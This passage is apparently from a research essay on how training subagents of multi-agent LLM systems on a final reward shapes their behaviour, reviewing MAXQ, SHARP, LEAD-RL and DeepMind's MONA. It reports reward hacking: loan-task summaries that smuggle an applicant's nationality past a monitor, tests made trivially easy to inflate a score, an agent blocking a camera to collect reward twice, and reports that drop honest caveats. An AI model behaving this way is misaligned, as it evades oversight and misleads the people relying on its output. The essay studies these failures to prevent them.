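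The two reports could produce a similar trap. Suppose the orchestrator can resolve a caveat with one quick search, and that doing so raises the success rate after Report A to 70%. If it searches in a fraction $q$ of cases, the success rate after Report A is $0.5 + 0.2q$, which beats Report B's 60% only when $q$ is above one half. If $q$ starts below that, the final reward trains subagents to drop their caveats. As caveats become rarer, the orchestrator gets fewer chances to learn how to handle them. The system could end up at 60% when 70% was available, even though every update followed the gradient of the final reward.

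### Doors, taxis and the value of how a subtask ends

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task among subroutines, have formalized this problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy permits. It is recursively optimal if each subroutine does the best it can on its own subtask, given how the subroutines below it behave.

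Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to get from the left room of a small maze to a goal in the right room, with a reward of −1 for each move. One subroutine gets the robot out of the left room and another takes it on to the goal. Two doors connect the rooms, the upper one 2 moves from the goal and the lower one 6. If the exit subtask treats both doors as equally good, the robot learns to leave by the nearer one. From a spot 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower, it takes the lower door, and the whole trip takes 8 moves instead of 6. Each subroutine is optimal for its own subtask, so the policy is recursively optimal, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

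The robot would choose correctly if the exit subtask came with an extra reward of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. In MAXQ the programmer has to guess these values. A subtask grader for the founding-date reports also has to guess, and a score of 0.9 for Report A is in effect a bad guess at what that report is worth to the rest of the task. Even a natural-seeming definition of a subtask can go badly wrong. In a variant Dietterich describes, leaving the right room also counted as completing the right-room subtask, and from most positions the robot would walk back and forth between the rooms forever.

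Dietterich chose recursive optimality, despite knowing what would be lost, because it lets a program learn each subtask without reference to its context. The same subroutine can then be used in many places and ignore most of the world.

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to let subroutines ignore irrelevant facts while keeping hierarchical optimality. They worked in a programming language based on Lisp, called ALisp, in which the programmer writes the subroutines but leaves some choices open for learning. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchical Q-Function Decomposition*, describe how ALisp splits the value $Q$ of making choice $u$ in situation $\omega$:

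$$Q(\omega, u) = Q_r(\omega, u) + Q_c(\omega, u) + Q_e(\omega, u)$$

$Q_r$ is the expected reward while the chosen action is under way, $Q_c$ is the expected reward from then until the subroutine exits, and $Q_e$ is the expected reward after it exits. For a taxi driving to pick up a passenger, $Q_r$ is the expected reward for the next move, $Q_c$ is the expected reward for the rest of the drive, and $Q_e$ is the expected reward for delivering that passenger and serving all the later ones. MAXQ has only $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, plus any exit values the programmer supplies.

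When the final reward is a subagent's only reward, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are zero for all of its choices, so training depends only on $Q_e$. If the subagent instead receives a subtask reward when it delivers its report, $Q_e$ is zero and training depends on the other two terms. In the example, the final reward gives Report A a $Q_e$ of 0.5 and Report B a $Q_e$ of 0.6.

Marthi and colleagues tested a learner without $Q_e$ in a simulated taxi on a 6-by-6 grid. It learned a slightly worse policy than the learners that took exit values into account, because it was too willing to accept generous passengers who wanted to go to remote places. The fare arrived before the subroutine ended, but the loss from being far from the next passenger came afterward. A subagent trained only on the quality of its report could make a similar mistake by using up a search budget that the orchestrator will need.

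One drawback of including $Q_e$ is that learning it accurately may take many more samples, because it sums up everything that happens later and so can depend on nearly every fact about the world. The 200 rollouts needed to compare the two reports are a small example.

But $Q_e$ affects a choice only if the choice changes the state in which the subroutine ends. A taxi driving to a given corner ends up there whichever streets it takes, so what happens afterwards doesn't affect which route is best. Marthi and colleagues note that this condition is fragile. If the state also includes the taxi's fuel level, the route matters again because some routes use more fuel. For the founding-date subagent, the exit state is its report plus the time and money it has used. If two search queries lead to the same report and use the same time and money, the final reward is the same on average for both. The final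 reward can therefore influence the subagent's choices only through parts of the exit state that the subagent can change and that affect the orchestrator's later success.

### What a subagent can't see

The analysis so far is conditional on $o$, so if the user's question isn't in the subagent's context, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, a]$ averages over all the questions that could have produced the same request. The subagent then can't act differently depending on which one the user asked.

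Suppose 90% of requests for a founding date come from comparisons like the one in the example, and the other 10% come from users who want the exact date and benefit from the caveats.

| User's question | Share of requests | Success after Report A | Success after Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company was older? | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| When exactly was it founded? | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Average | | 53% | 58% |

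A subagent that sees only the request does best by always writing Report B, even though this halves the success rate for users who want the exact date. A subagent that could also see the question would write Report B for comparisons and Report A for exact dates, and the system would succeed 62% of the time. The habit learned without seeing the question also depends on the mix of questions in training, because Report A becomes the better choice once exact-date questions make up more than 20% of requests. If exact-date questions later rose to half of requests, subagents trained to write Report B would still leave out caveats, which would lower the success rate by 15 percentage points.

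Habits like this can look like planning. Peshkin and colleagues trained two simulated soccer players as a team on a 6-by-5 grid. Each player could see who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring squares, but not where the goal was. The players had no memory, and the only reward came when the ball went into a goal. They still learned to pass, and without the passing action the team did significantly worse against two of the three kinds of opponent. Since the players couldn't tell where they were relative to the goal, the researchers suspect that they passed whenever an opponent stood in front of them. A pass could help produce a goal several moves later, but a player didn't need to work that out, because training had already averaged over thousands of games.

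Some evidence of this comes from language models. *MRC-MMAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to answer questions about images in several roles. A solver searches for evidence and proposes an answer, and an inspector either accepts the answer or sends the solver back to continue. The inspector has no access to the correct answer and must decide before the outcome is known. All the roles share credit for the whole rollout. When only the solver was trained, the inspector sent back 98.3% of answers if it decided without reasoning first, and 68.5% if it reasoned. After the inspector was trained too, it sent back 60.4%, and the share of wrong decisions fell from 10.4% to 5.3%.

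This supports the claim that a role can learn from an outcome it never observes, but it isn't a clean test of a subagent trained on the final reward. The inspector's input includes the question and the solver's whole history, which is much more than most subagents get. The reward also includes a term, with a weight of 0.2, for whether the inspector's decision was good.

Developers can give a subagent more information about the wider task. In Marthi and colleagues' system, a parent subroutine passes its child a table of the value of each possible exit state, and the child uses those values when it chooses. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a simpler option for MAXQ, including the relevant facts about the wider task among the subtask's parameters. The designer can then get hierarchical optimality where it matters and leave those facts out elsewhere.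 An orchestrator could do something similar by telling the subagent, in one sentence, that the orchestrator needs the year only for a comparison and has few turns left.

A MATPO worker can learn to write Report A for one user and Report B for another because it gets the user's question. A WideSeek-R1 subagent that gets only its subtask can learn habits that are good for the average task, but it can't identify the larger task it is part of.

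## How the route from final reward to subagent changes its training

Some systems that train on a final reward leave the subagents untrained, and some adjust the reward before it reaches them. The table shows, for five arrangements, the latest event that can change the update to a subagent's tokens.

| How the subagent is trained | Latest event that can change its update |
|---|---|
| Frozen while the orchestrator learns | None, because there is no update |
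| Shared credit | The final grade |
| Final reward plus an estimate of the subagent's contribution | The final grade, and the grade of a second answer written without its report |
| Final reward filtered by a judge of its report | The final grade |
| Subtask reward only | The scoring of its own report |

Shared credit and its two adjusted versions give the subagent the same training horizon as the orchestrator. They differ in how much of the signal reflects the subagent's own work, which affects how much the subagent can learn from a grade that arrives after it has ended.

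### Frozen subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the model of that name, describes what Zhang considers the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The Kimi team runs the subagents from fixed intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved partway through training) and updates only the orchestrator. A subagent's report, like a web page, enters training as text that the orchestrator reads and responds to.

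The team chose this design to avoid unstable training and difficulty telling which agents deserve credit for a result. The orchestrator's reward is the quality of the final result plus two temporary bonuses. One is for starting subagents, so that the orchestrator doesn't default to doing everything itself. The other is for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish, so that it doesn't start many of them needlessly. This second bonus depends on what the subagents do, but it only teaches the orchestrator to assign subtasks that a subagent can finish.

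The founding-date subagent would learn nothing from this training, regardless of the grade given twenty turns later. It would keep the habits and any goals its checkpoint already had, so it wouldn't necessarily be short-sighted. If earlier training rewarded that model for completing long tasks, the subagent may have learned something from those rewards.

The final reward can also affect subagents after training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Coordination* that a developer may freeze the subagents during training and then use the updated weights for both roles. Those subagents run on weights that the final reward has shaped through the orchestrator's tokens. Moonshot released a single post-trained checkpoint of K2.5, so anyone who builds a team of agents from it will probably use the same weights for both roles. A developer who froze subagents to keep them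 short-sighted would also have to keep them on the old weights after training.

Freezing subagents is still common. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a product page, lists the same training method for the later K2.6, which can direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. *E³-Orch* (2026) also treats the subagents as part of the orchestrator's environment. *DynaFlow* (2026) trains only its main agent, which learns to imitate the first turns of a teacher model's successful attempts.

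Some developers instead train the subagent and keep the main model frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search subagent called QAgent that gets a reward of 1 if a frozen model answers correctly from the documents QAgent found, and 0 otherwise. QAgent's training horizon ends when the frozen model's answer is graded. The frozen model can't learn to use reports better, so if it gives caveats too much weight, the subagent can only adapt to that weakness.

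### Hiding one report to see what changes

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that adds an estimate of each worker's contribution. After a rollout, the program hides one worker's report, keeps the rest of the rollout and has the planner answer again. With $R$ for the grade of the real answer, $R_{\text{without}}$ for the grade of the answer written without the report (each 0 or 1), and $T$ for the average validity of the worker's tool calls, the worker's reward is

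$$0.9\,R + 0.9\,(R - R_{\text{without}}) + 0.1\,T$$

Leaving tool calls aside, a worker gets 1.8 if its report changed a wrong answer into a right one, and −0.9 if it changed a right answer into a wrong one. If the report made no difference, the worker gets 0.9 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then normalises these rewards for each worker across the group of rollouts.

The worker's training horizon still ends at the final grade, because the second answer, though it comes after the first, isn't a consequence of the hidden report. The correction also doesn't usually change which actions training favours, because $R_{\text{without}}$, like the group mean, mostly doesn't depend on what the worker did. So before normalisation, SHARP pushes the worker in the same direction as the plain final reward would, and can do so with less noise. The exception is when other agents reacted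 to the report before the program hid it, because their reactions stay in the rollout. In the example of the two founding-date reports, SHARP would still favour Report B, which leaves out the honest doubt.

SHARP describes a real case of this kind. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't exist yet, so the planner answered that there was no formal party. The answer key had "Democratic-Republican", so the grade was 0. With the report hidden, the planner guessed Democratic-Republican and got 1. In training, this worker would get −0.9 for its report, whereas shared credit would give it the same 0 as the other agents. SHARP presents the worker as a harmful subagent whose behavior training should discourage, but the worker was right about the history, and the fault lay in the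 question and its answer key. When the grader is wrong, measuring a report's effect on the grade more accurately also makes the worker train harder on the grader's mistake.

In the same measurements, hiding a subagent's report after SHARP training left the grade unchanged for about 83% of subagents. It turned a right answer into a wrong one for 12.96% and a wrong answer into a right one for 4.40%. Some of the reports that made no difference may still have been useful, since if two reports contain the same fact, hiding either one alone may not change the answer. But under shared credit, most subagents in such a system would be updated on a grade that their own report didn't change.

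Reducing this noise seems to help. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 47.00% with shared credit alone, 48.00% when only workers also got contribution credit, 47.60% when only the planner did, and 50.76% when both did. The test set had only 200 questions, so if the system answered each one once, every score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The extra answers roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

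### A judge of each report

Wu and colleagues' method, LEAD-RL, keeps the shared signal but checks it against a judgment of each report. The judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, receives the user's question, the reference answer, the subtask, the report and what the subagent's tools returned, but not the orchestrator's final answer or the grade.

The judge labels a report helpful if it contains accurate, supported information that brings the answer closer, which can include ruling out a plausible wrong answer. A report is harmful if it makes a confident, misleading claim that pushes the investigation the wrong way. Everything else is neutral, including a correct guess without evidence and any report that the judge labels with a confidence below 0.8. The training program then combines the label with the rollout's advantage:

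| Label | Rollout did better than its group | Rollout did worse than its group |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Keep the positive signal | Set the signal to zero |
| Neutral | Keep the positive signal | Keep the negative signal |
| Harmful | Set the signal to zero | Keep the negative signal |

LEAD-RL runs four rollouts per question. If only one ends in a right answer, that rollout's advantage is about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Suppose the founding-date subagent reports the correct year all four times, and the judge labels every report helpful. The subagent then gets +1.73 once and zero three times, whereas shared credit would have given it −0.58 for each of three correct reports.

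A helpful report gets no reward if the rollout fails, so the final grade still determines whether training reinforces good work, and the subagent's training horizon ends at that grade. If a developer used the judge's label alone, it would be a subtask reward.

This filter, unlike SHARP's correction, can change which report training favours on average. Report A, which includes the caveat, leads to success 50% of the time, and Report B, which omits it, does so 60% of the time. If the subagent writes each report half the time and the group is large, a success scores about +0.90 and a failure about −1.11.

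| Treatment | Average signal for Report A | Average signal for Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Filter, both reports helpful | +0.45 | +0.54 |
| Filter, A helpful and B neutral | +0.45 | +0.10 |

When the judge rates both reports helpful, training still favours Report B, but by less than half as much as under shared credit. If the judge rates Report B only neutral because it omits the conflict, training favours Report A, even though Report A leads to fewer right answers. A judge can keep training from penalising a subagent for honest doubts that the orchestrator handles badly. It might not have protected the worker in the Virginia case, because it also reads the reference answer and is instructed to count misleading claims that lead away from that answer as harmful.

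### Four versions of one system on BrowseComp

Wu and colleagues compared these arrangements on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. All the versions started from the same model, already trained on examples of delegation. The same judge labelled the subagents' reports. The last column counts sequential steps, so when several subagents ran at once, it includes only the longest run.

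| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Frozen subagents | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Filtered credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Training on the final grade made the subagents' reports worse, according to the judge. The share of helpful reports fell by six points under shared credit but hardly changed when the subagents were frozen. The one-point rise in harmful reports is small and may be due to chance.

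Noise is a plausible explanation. The run with shared credit had 34 updates of about 128 rollouts each, or about 4,400 in total. If it takes about 200 rollouts with a choice and 200 without it to detect that the choice changes the success rate by ten points, the subagents could have learned a few important habits in this run, but hardly any of the many small ones that make up a good search. The run also reinforced every misleading report in a successful rollout.

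Other explanations are possible. Both roles share weights, so updates to the orchestrator's tokens could have changed how the subagents write. The orchestrator may also have started handing out different subtasks. Or the final reward may have favoured reports that suited the orchestrator but not the judge, as with Report B, though one would then expect accuracy to rise, and it didn't. Shared credit did affect the system as a whole, cutting the number of sequential steps by a fifth.

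So a subagent's training horizon can extend to the final grade even if the signal is too noisy to teach it much about what leads to a good grade. I don't think this evidence supports a stronger claim.

The comparison uses one benchmark and one training run per version. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and most of the gaps between versions are not much larger than that. The run with filtered credit had 60 updates, while the other two had 34 and 35. Since LEAD-RL trained on this judge's labels, its high share of helpful reports partly shows that it learned to satisfy the judge. The drop under shared credit doesn't have this problem. Wu and colleagues call their explanation for the gains a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't measure what the subagents aim at.

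### Is noise the whole problem?

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested shared credit more widely, on math and programming problems, using small Qwen3 models of three sizes in three workflows. In the first, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer gives the final answer. In the second, three voters answer independently and an aggregator combines their answers. In the third, an evaluator reads a generator's attempt and can send it back for revision.

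They found plenty of misplaced credit. On the mathematics problems, 25% to 36% of the rewarded solutions were themselves wrong, depending on the workflow. Every workflow still improved on its untrained version. With the largest model and shared weights, the workflow with an orchestrator went from 54.8% to 69.6% on mathematics after 190 training steps of 512 rollouts each. That is about 97,000 rollouts, more than twenty times as many as in Wu and colleagues' run. The two studies differ in many other ways, but this result fits the idea that enough rollouts can average out much of the noise.

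Noise was only part of what held the subagents back. In one run with voters, Zeng and colleagues replaced shared credit with a pure subtask reward, which graded each voter on its own answer. The voters still ended up less accurate than a single model trained alone, so shared credit did not create the gap, although it widened the gap late in training.

Another cause was that the training program, like WideSeek-R1's, gave more weight to tokens in short outputs. In a voting workflow with shared weights, the aggregator wrote about 160 tokens and each voter about 2,200, yet the aggregator accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient's magnitude. Early in training, these voters lagged behind voters with their own weights, and reweighting the outputs by length closed more than half of that gap. A WideSeek-R1 subagent could also learn slowly just because it writes more than the others.

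A short training horizon can even produce better workers. Zeng and colleagues trained the large model alone, on its own answers, and then put it in every role of the workflow with an orchestrator. It scored 76.1%, compared with 69.6% for the version trained on the final reward. However, each of these workers tries to solve the whole problem, so the answer key for the task also works for the subtask. No such key exists when, for example, an orchestrator decides halfway through a search to ask for a founding date.

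The workflow with an evaluator gives the clearest sign that a later outcome can change an earlier step. With the largest model and separate trainable weights for each role, the accuracy of the generator's first attempts fell from 47% to 40%, while final accuracy rose from 48% to 75%. The generator had learned to finish a first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right. The other 60% of first attempts hit the length limit, the evaluator sent them back, and the generator completed many of them on a later turn. Scoring only first attempts would have discouraged this behavior.

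The strategy is partly a way to get more room to write, since a single model with three times the length limit did about as well. The study used small models without tools and trained each version only once. But the first attempts changed in a way that only the later turns can explain, and those turns depended directly on how each attempt had ended. By contrast, a worker has much less to learn from when its report makes no difference to the grade five times out of six.

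## Experiments in which an early step is trained on a later outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares training an early step with and without a later reward, keeping everything else the same, on three small tasks. This comparison shows how the later reward affects the early step. The paper's aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. It doesn't study subagents, but each experiment includes ordinary training runs, in which an early step gets credit for a later result. These runs are the closest controlled evidence on what shared credit might teach a subagent.

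### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

MONA is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action

$$\arg\max_a \big(r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s_{i+1})]\big)$$

where $v(s_{i+1})$ is the total reward the model can expect from the next state onwards. MONA drops this term and uses an overseer's judgement instead:

$$\arg\max_a \big(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big)$$

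Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action led to. For the founding-date subagent, the overseer would rate the report by how useful it expects the report to be to the orchestrator, and the subagent would be trained on that rating.

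A MONA-trained model can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, provided the overseer can see why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval always equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy for the whole task. When a strategy earns reward for reasons the overseer didn't foresee, ordinary training reinforces it but MONA doesn't.

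Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* makes this precise using "control incentives". An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. This requires a causal path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. A MONA agent has a control incentive over the immediate result of its action and over the reward and approval for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has control incentives over later states and rewards. By the same reasoning, shared credit gives a subagent a control incentive over how the orchestrator uses the subagent's report.

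The theorem describes what the training objective rewards and doesn't establish what a network learns from it. A model trained one step at a time could still learn the first half of a longer strategy if that half scored well by itself. It would also still have an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval.

### A summary and a decision

In the loan task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads a loan application and summarises the facts that matter for the decision. The same model then sees only this summary and accepts or rejects the application. The decision isn't supposed to depend on the applicant's nationality, so a frozen copy of the model monitors the summaries and subtracts up to 1 point for references to nationality. The decision earns +1 if it matches a stored label and −1 if it doesn't.

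Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that breaking this rule would earn more reward. They labelled each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then assigned each applicant a nationality according to the resulting label. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the label in 70% of cases, while nationality predicts it in all of them. A model that decides without knowing the nationality can average a reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

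Ordinary and MONA training used the same rewards, but in the ordinary runs the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary, whereas in the MONA runs only the monitor's score did.

With ordinary training, the average reward for decisions rose above the 0.4 ceiling because the summaries began to carry the barred information. The monitor rarely flagged anything. With MONA, the summaries stayed neutral and the model scored about 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing the nationality in each application while keeping the label and all the other facts. This sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but hardly changed the MONA model's. They repeated each kind of training five times.

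The monitor's penalty for open references to nationality doesn't seem to have caused this. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded such references, and the results were much the same.

The MONA runs also provide evidence about the effect of shared weights, which complicated the results from WideSeek-R1 and LEAD-RL. In the loan task, the summary writer shares weights with the decision-maker, and the MONA runs trained those weights on the grades for decisions, but the summaries stayed neutral. At least in this task, sharing weights with a role that learns from the outcome wasn't enough to change the early step. The summaries changed only when their own tokens were trained on the outcome.

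### A frozen model makes the decision

A subagent hands its report to another instance and doesn't make the final decision. One variant of the loan task is closer to this setup than the main experiment. In that variant, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step training but replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A frozen model read the summary and made a decision, and they used the grade for that decision as the approval for the summary.

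The writer had no later step of its own to prepare for, and the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate with it. The writer still quickly learned to steer the frozen model. As before, changing the applicant's nationality changed the decisions.

I think this is the most important result in *MONA* for the subagent question, because it separates run length from training horizon. The writer took one step, which the training program treated as a complete episode. But the program couldn't compute the reward until another model had read the summary and acted on it, so the writer's training horizon extended to that model's decision. In the terms of Theorem 3.1, the approval now came causally after the decision, which gave the writer a control incentive over it. The founding-date subagent is in the same position under shared credit, except that its reader is also learning and takes twenty turns instead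 of one.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They describe a range of ways to set this approval. At one end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. In between, the overseer or the AI plays the task out in a simulator. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

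An accurate enough forecast can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan task asked a prediction market how well each summary would do. Traders might notice that a summary conveyed the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted the summary to convey it. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why it would do well. This is an example of Carlsmith's overseer who predicts outcomes.

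### How much the two steps depended on each other

In the ordinary runs, the same network wrote the summaries and read them. A high score could therefore mean that any reader would have reacted to the summaries in the same way, or that the writing and reading had adapted to each other. To tell these apart, Farquhar and colleagues gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the two scores:

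$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{own}}}$$

$R_{\text{own}}$ is the trained model's average reward when it makes the decision itself, and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ is the frozen model's average reward on the same summaries.

Under MONA, the trained model's advantage over the frozen one was about 50%. If the trained model averages 0.4, the frozen one averages about 0.2, which means the trained model decides correctly 70% of the time and the frozen one 60%. A neutral summary doesn't bias its reader either way, so the trained model's advantage comes from having learned to make better decisions.

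Under ordinary training, the advantage started low and gradually rose to about the same level. The low start means that early summaries worked nearly as well on a frozen reader, which had never trained with the writer. Later, the trained reader got better at using the summaries while the frozen reader got worse. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as two strategies learned in sequence, one that exploits how the base model already makes decisions and one that requires coordination between the steps. The evidence for coordination is the rise in the advantage together with the frozen reader's decline. The final level alone could reflect ordinary skill, because MONA reached it too.

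If subagents develop in the same way, those trained with shared credit would first learn habits that work with almost any orchestrator and then habits that suit the one they train with. A developer could check for this by pairing trained subagents with an orchestrator from an earlier checkpoint.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the test-writing task, a model reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases, and then writes a solution. A judge model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The solution's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length, and has ten times the weight of the test score.

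Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The measured reward went up, but the solutions did badly on separate tests that the model hadn't written. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests, and its solution to the sorting problem did sort the list.

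The judge gave full marks to a hard test if it was correct, so the early step's own reward gave the model little reason to prefer easy tests, while the later reward gave it a strong one. Because the model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues think this affected what the model tried during training.

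In a two-step task, an experimenter can only include the later reward or leave it out. The third task, a simulated world called Camera Dropbox, allows settings in between. On a 4-by-4 grid, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get the reward twice.

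Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training counted rewards, from one to the full fifty. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more moves, the agent began doing it only at longer horizons. So the behavior depended on whether the horizon was long enough to include the payoff. In a separate test with a neural network, they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and one-step training removed the habit, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

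The gridworld results are less informative about how easily a real model would learn such behavior, because the main comparison used value iteration. This method calculates the best policy for a given horizon by working backwards from the last step, rather than learning it from a few hundred noisy grades.

In an unsuccessful fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. If training counted the rewards from the whole series, the agents could do best by letting the one with the higher limit win each auction for almost nothing. They sometimes cooperated during training and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the longer episodes and to having two agents learning at once. Subagent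 training has both features, so it may never settle on the strategy that earns the most, even if its horizon reaches the final grade.

### Follow-ups to the loan and camera tasks

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA. These figures come from DeepMind's released data, so they aren't an independent replication. Heath's new experiments replace perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once.

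*Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, tests a version of the loan task in which an open 7-billion-parameter model reasons about the application and gives its recommendation in a single response. Apart from small rewards for format, the reward depended only on the recommendation, but GRPO applied the same advantage to the reasoning. The labels depended entirely on nationality, and after training about 99.5% of the recommendations matched them.

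The reasoning changed as well. The researchers took responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning unchanged and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so most of the effect came through the reasoning, although nothing graded its content. This extends the basic finding to another model and to the algorithm that MATPO uses, but here one instance wrote both the early and late text in one context.

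### Advisors that learn from another model's results

In the frozen-decider experiment, the writer and the reader came from the same model family. A newer, similar line of work removes that limitation. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) trains a small Qwen model to write advice for a larger frozen model such as GPT-4o mini. The frozen model does the task, a grader scores the result, and GRPO trains the advisor on that score.

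In one of their tests, the frozen model writes reviews for five users, each of whom prefers a particular length between 10 and 1,000 words. Neither model is given these preferences, and the reward depends on how close the review comes to the right length. At first the advisor made up preferences. By the end of training its advice had converged on the real ones, and the average reward was 0.94 out of 1. The advisor could only have learned the preferences from the grades given to the frozen model's reviews. Its prompt included a hint to consider length. Without the hint it learned just as well, but needed about four times as much training.

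Another test is more like an orchestrator's long task. A frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash fixes software problems while an advisor, whose reward depends on both success and speed, gives it new advice every five steps. Without advice, the frozen model solved 61.2% of the problems and took 19.1 steps on average. An untrained advisor cut the average to 13.7 steps, but the success rate fell to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought the success rate back to 61.2%, with an average of 14.4 steps. The advisor had apparently learned which shortcuts would later keep the frozen model from solving the problem, though the test set had only 49 problems.

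Much of this advice also helped models that had no part in the training. With the software advisor, Gemini 3 Pro took 5.4 fewer steps per problem, and an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%. But the advice on review length worked less well on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o mini, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to the advisor having tailored its wording to GPT-4o mini. A writer can therefore adapt to a particular reader even when that reader is frozen. *AdviSD* (2026) uses this kind of outcome-trained advisor as a baseline.

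Training unsurprisingly makes an advisor better at influencing another model, since that is its job. A summary writer's job is closer to a subagent's. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains a model to summarise a person's past answers to questions, and rewards it according to how well a second model can use the summary to predict the person's answers, which can include answers the person hasn't given yet.

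*MaxIM* (2026), which also trains a summariser with reinforcement learning, shows that such a reward can easily fail to measure the summariser's work. A frozen model answers multiple-choice questions about a scientific paper from the summary alone. With the original questions, it got 67.5% right without any summary, partly because it could exploit the lengths of the options. After the researchers rewrote the wrong options, its score without a summary fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the frozen model would have answered correctly anyway, the summariser learns little from the reward, as with the SHARP subagents whose reports made no difference to the grade.

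### From two steps to twenty turns

The loan task makes learning from a later outcome unusually easy, because the decision-maker sees only the summary and the barred fact predicts the label perfectly. If one kind of summary led to the right decision every time and another kind 70% of the time, about ten summaries of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, by the same calculation that gave 200 of each for the two founding-date reports. Early in training, real summaries probably differed by less than this, but a subagent whose report is one of many would still get a much weaker signal.

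The writer also knew from its prompt that a future decision-maker would see only the summary, not the application. In this respect it resembles a MATPO worker more than a WideSeek-R1 subagent that sees only its subtask. The loan task therefore doesn't test whether a writer could learn to serve a later outcome without knowing how its summary would be used.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is also several generations old. A stronger model might need fewer attempts to find a way to steer its reader, or it might start with firmer habits of reporting honestly that training would have to overcome. Rerunning the frozen-decider experiment on a current model, with the reader's decision several turns away, would help settle this.

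Even a clear result from that experiment would concern the writer's behavior, and wouldn't establish that it had acquired a goal.

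## Whether the subagent comes to aim at the final outcome

The summary writer in the loan task learned to steer the decision that followed. It may have been aiming for a good grade on that decision, or it may only have learned wordings that tended to precede good grades. Either would have produced the same summaries. The founding-date subagent is just as ambiguous, because several goals could earn it the same reward in training and still lead it to act differently later.

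### Five things the subagent could have learned

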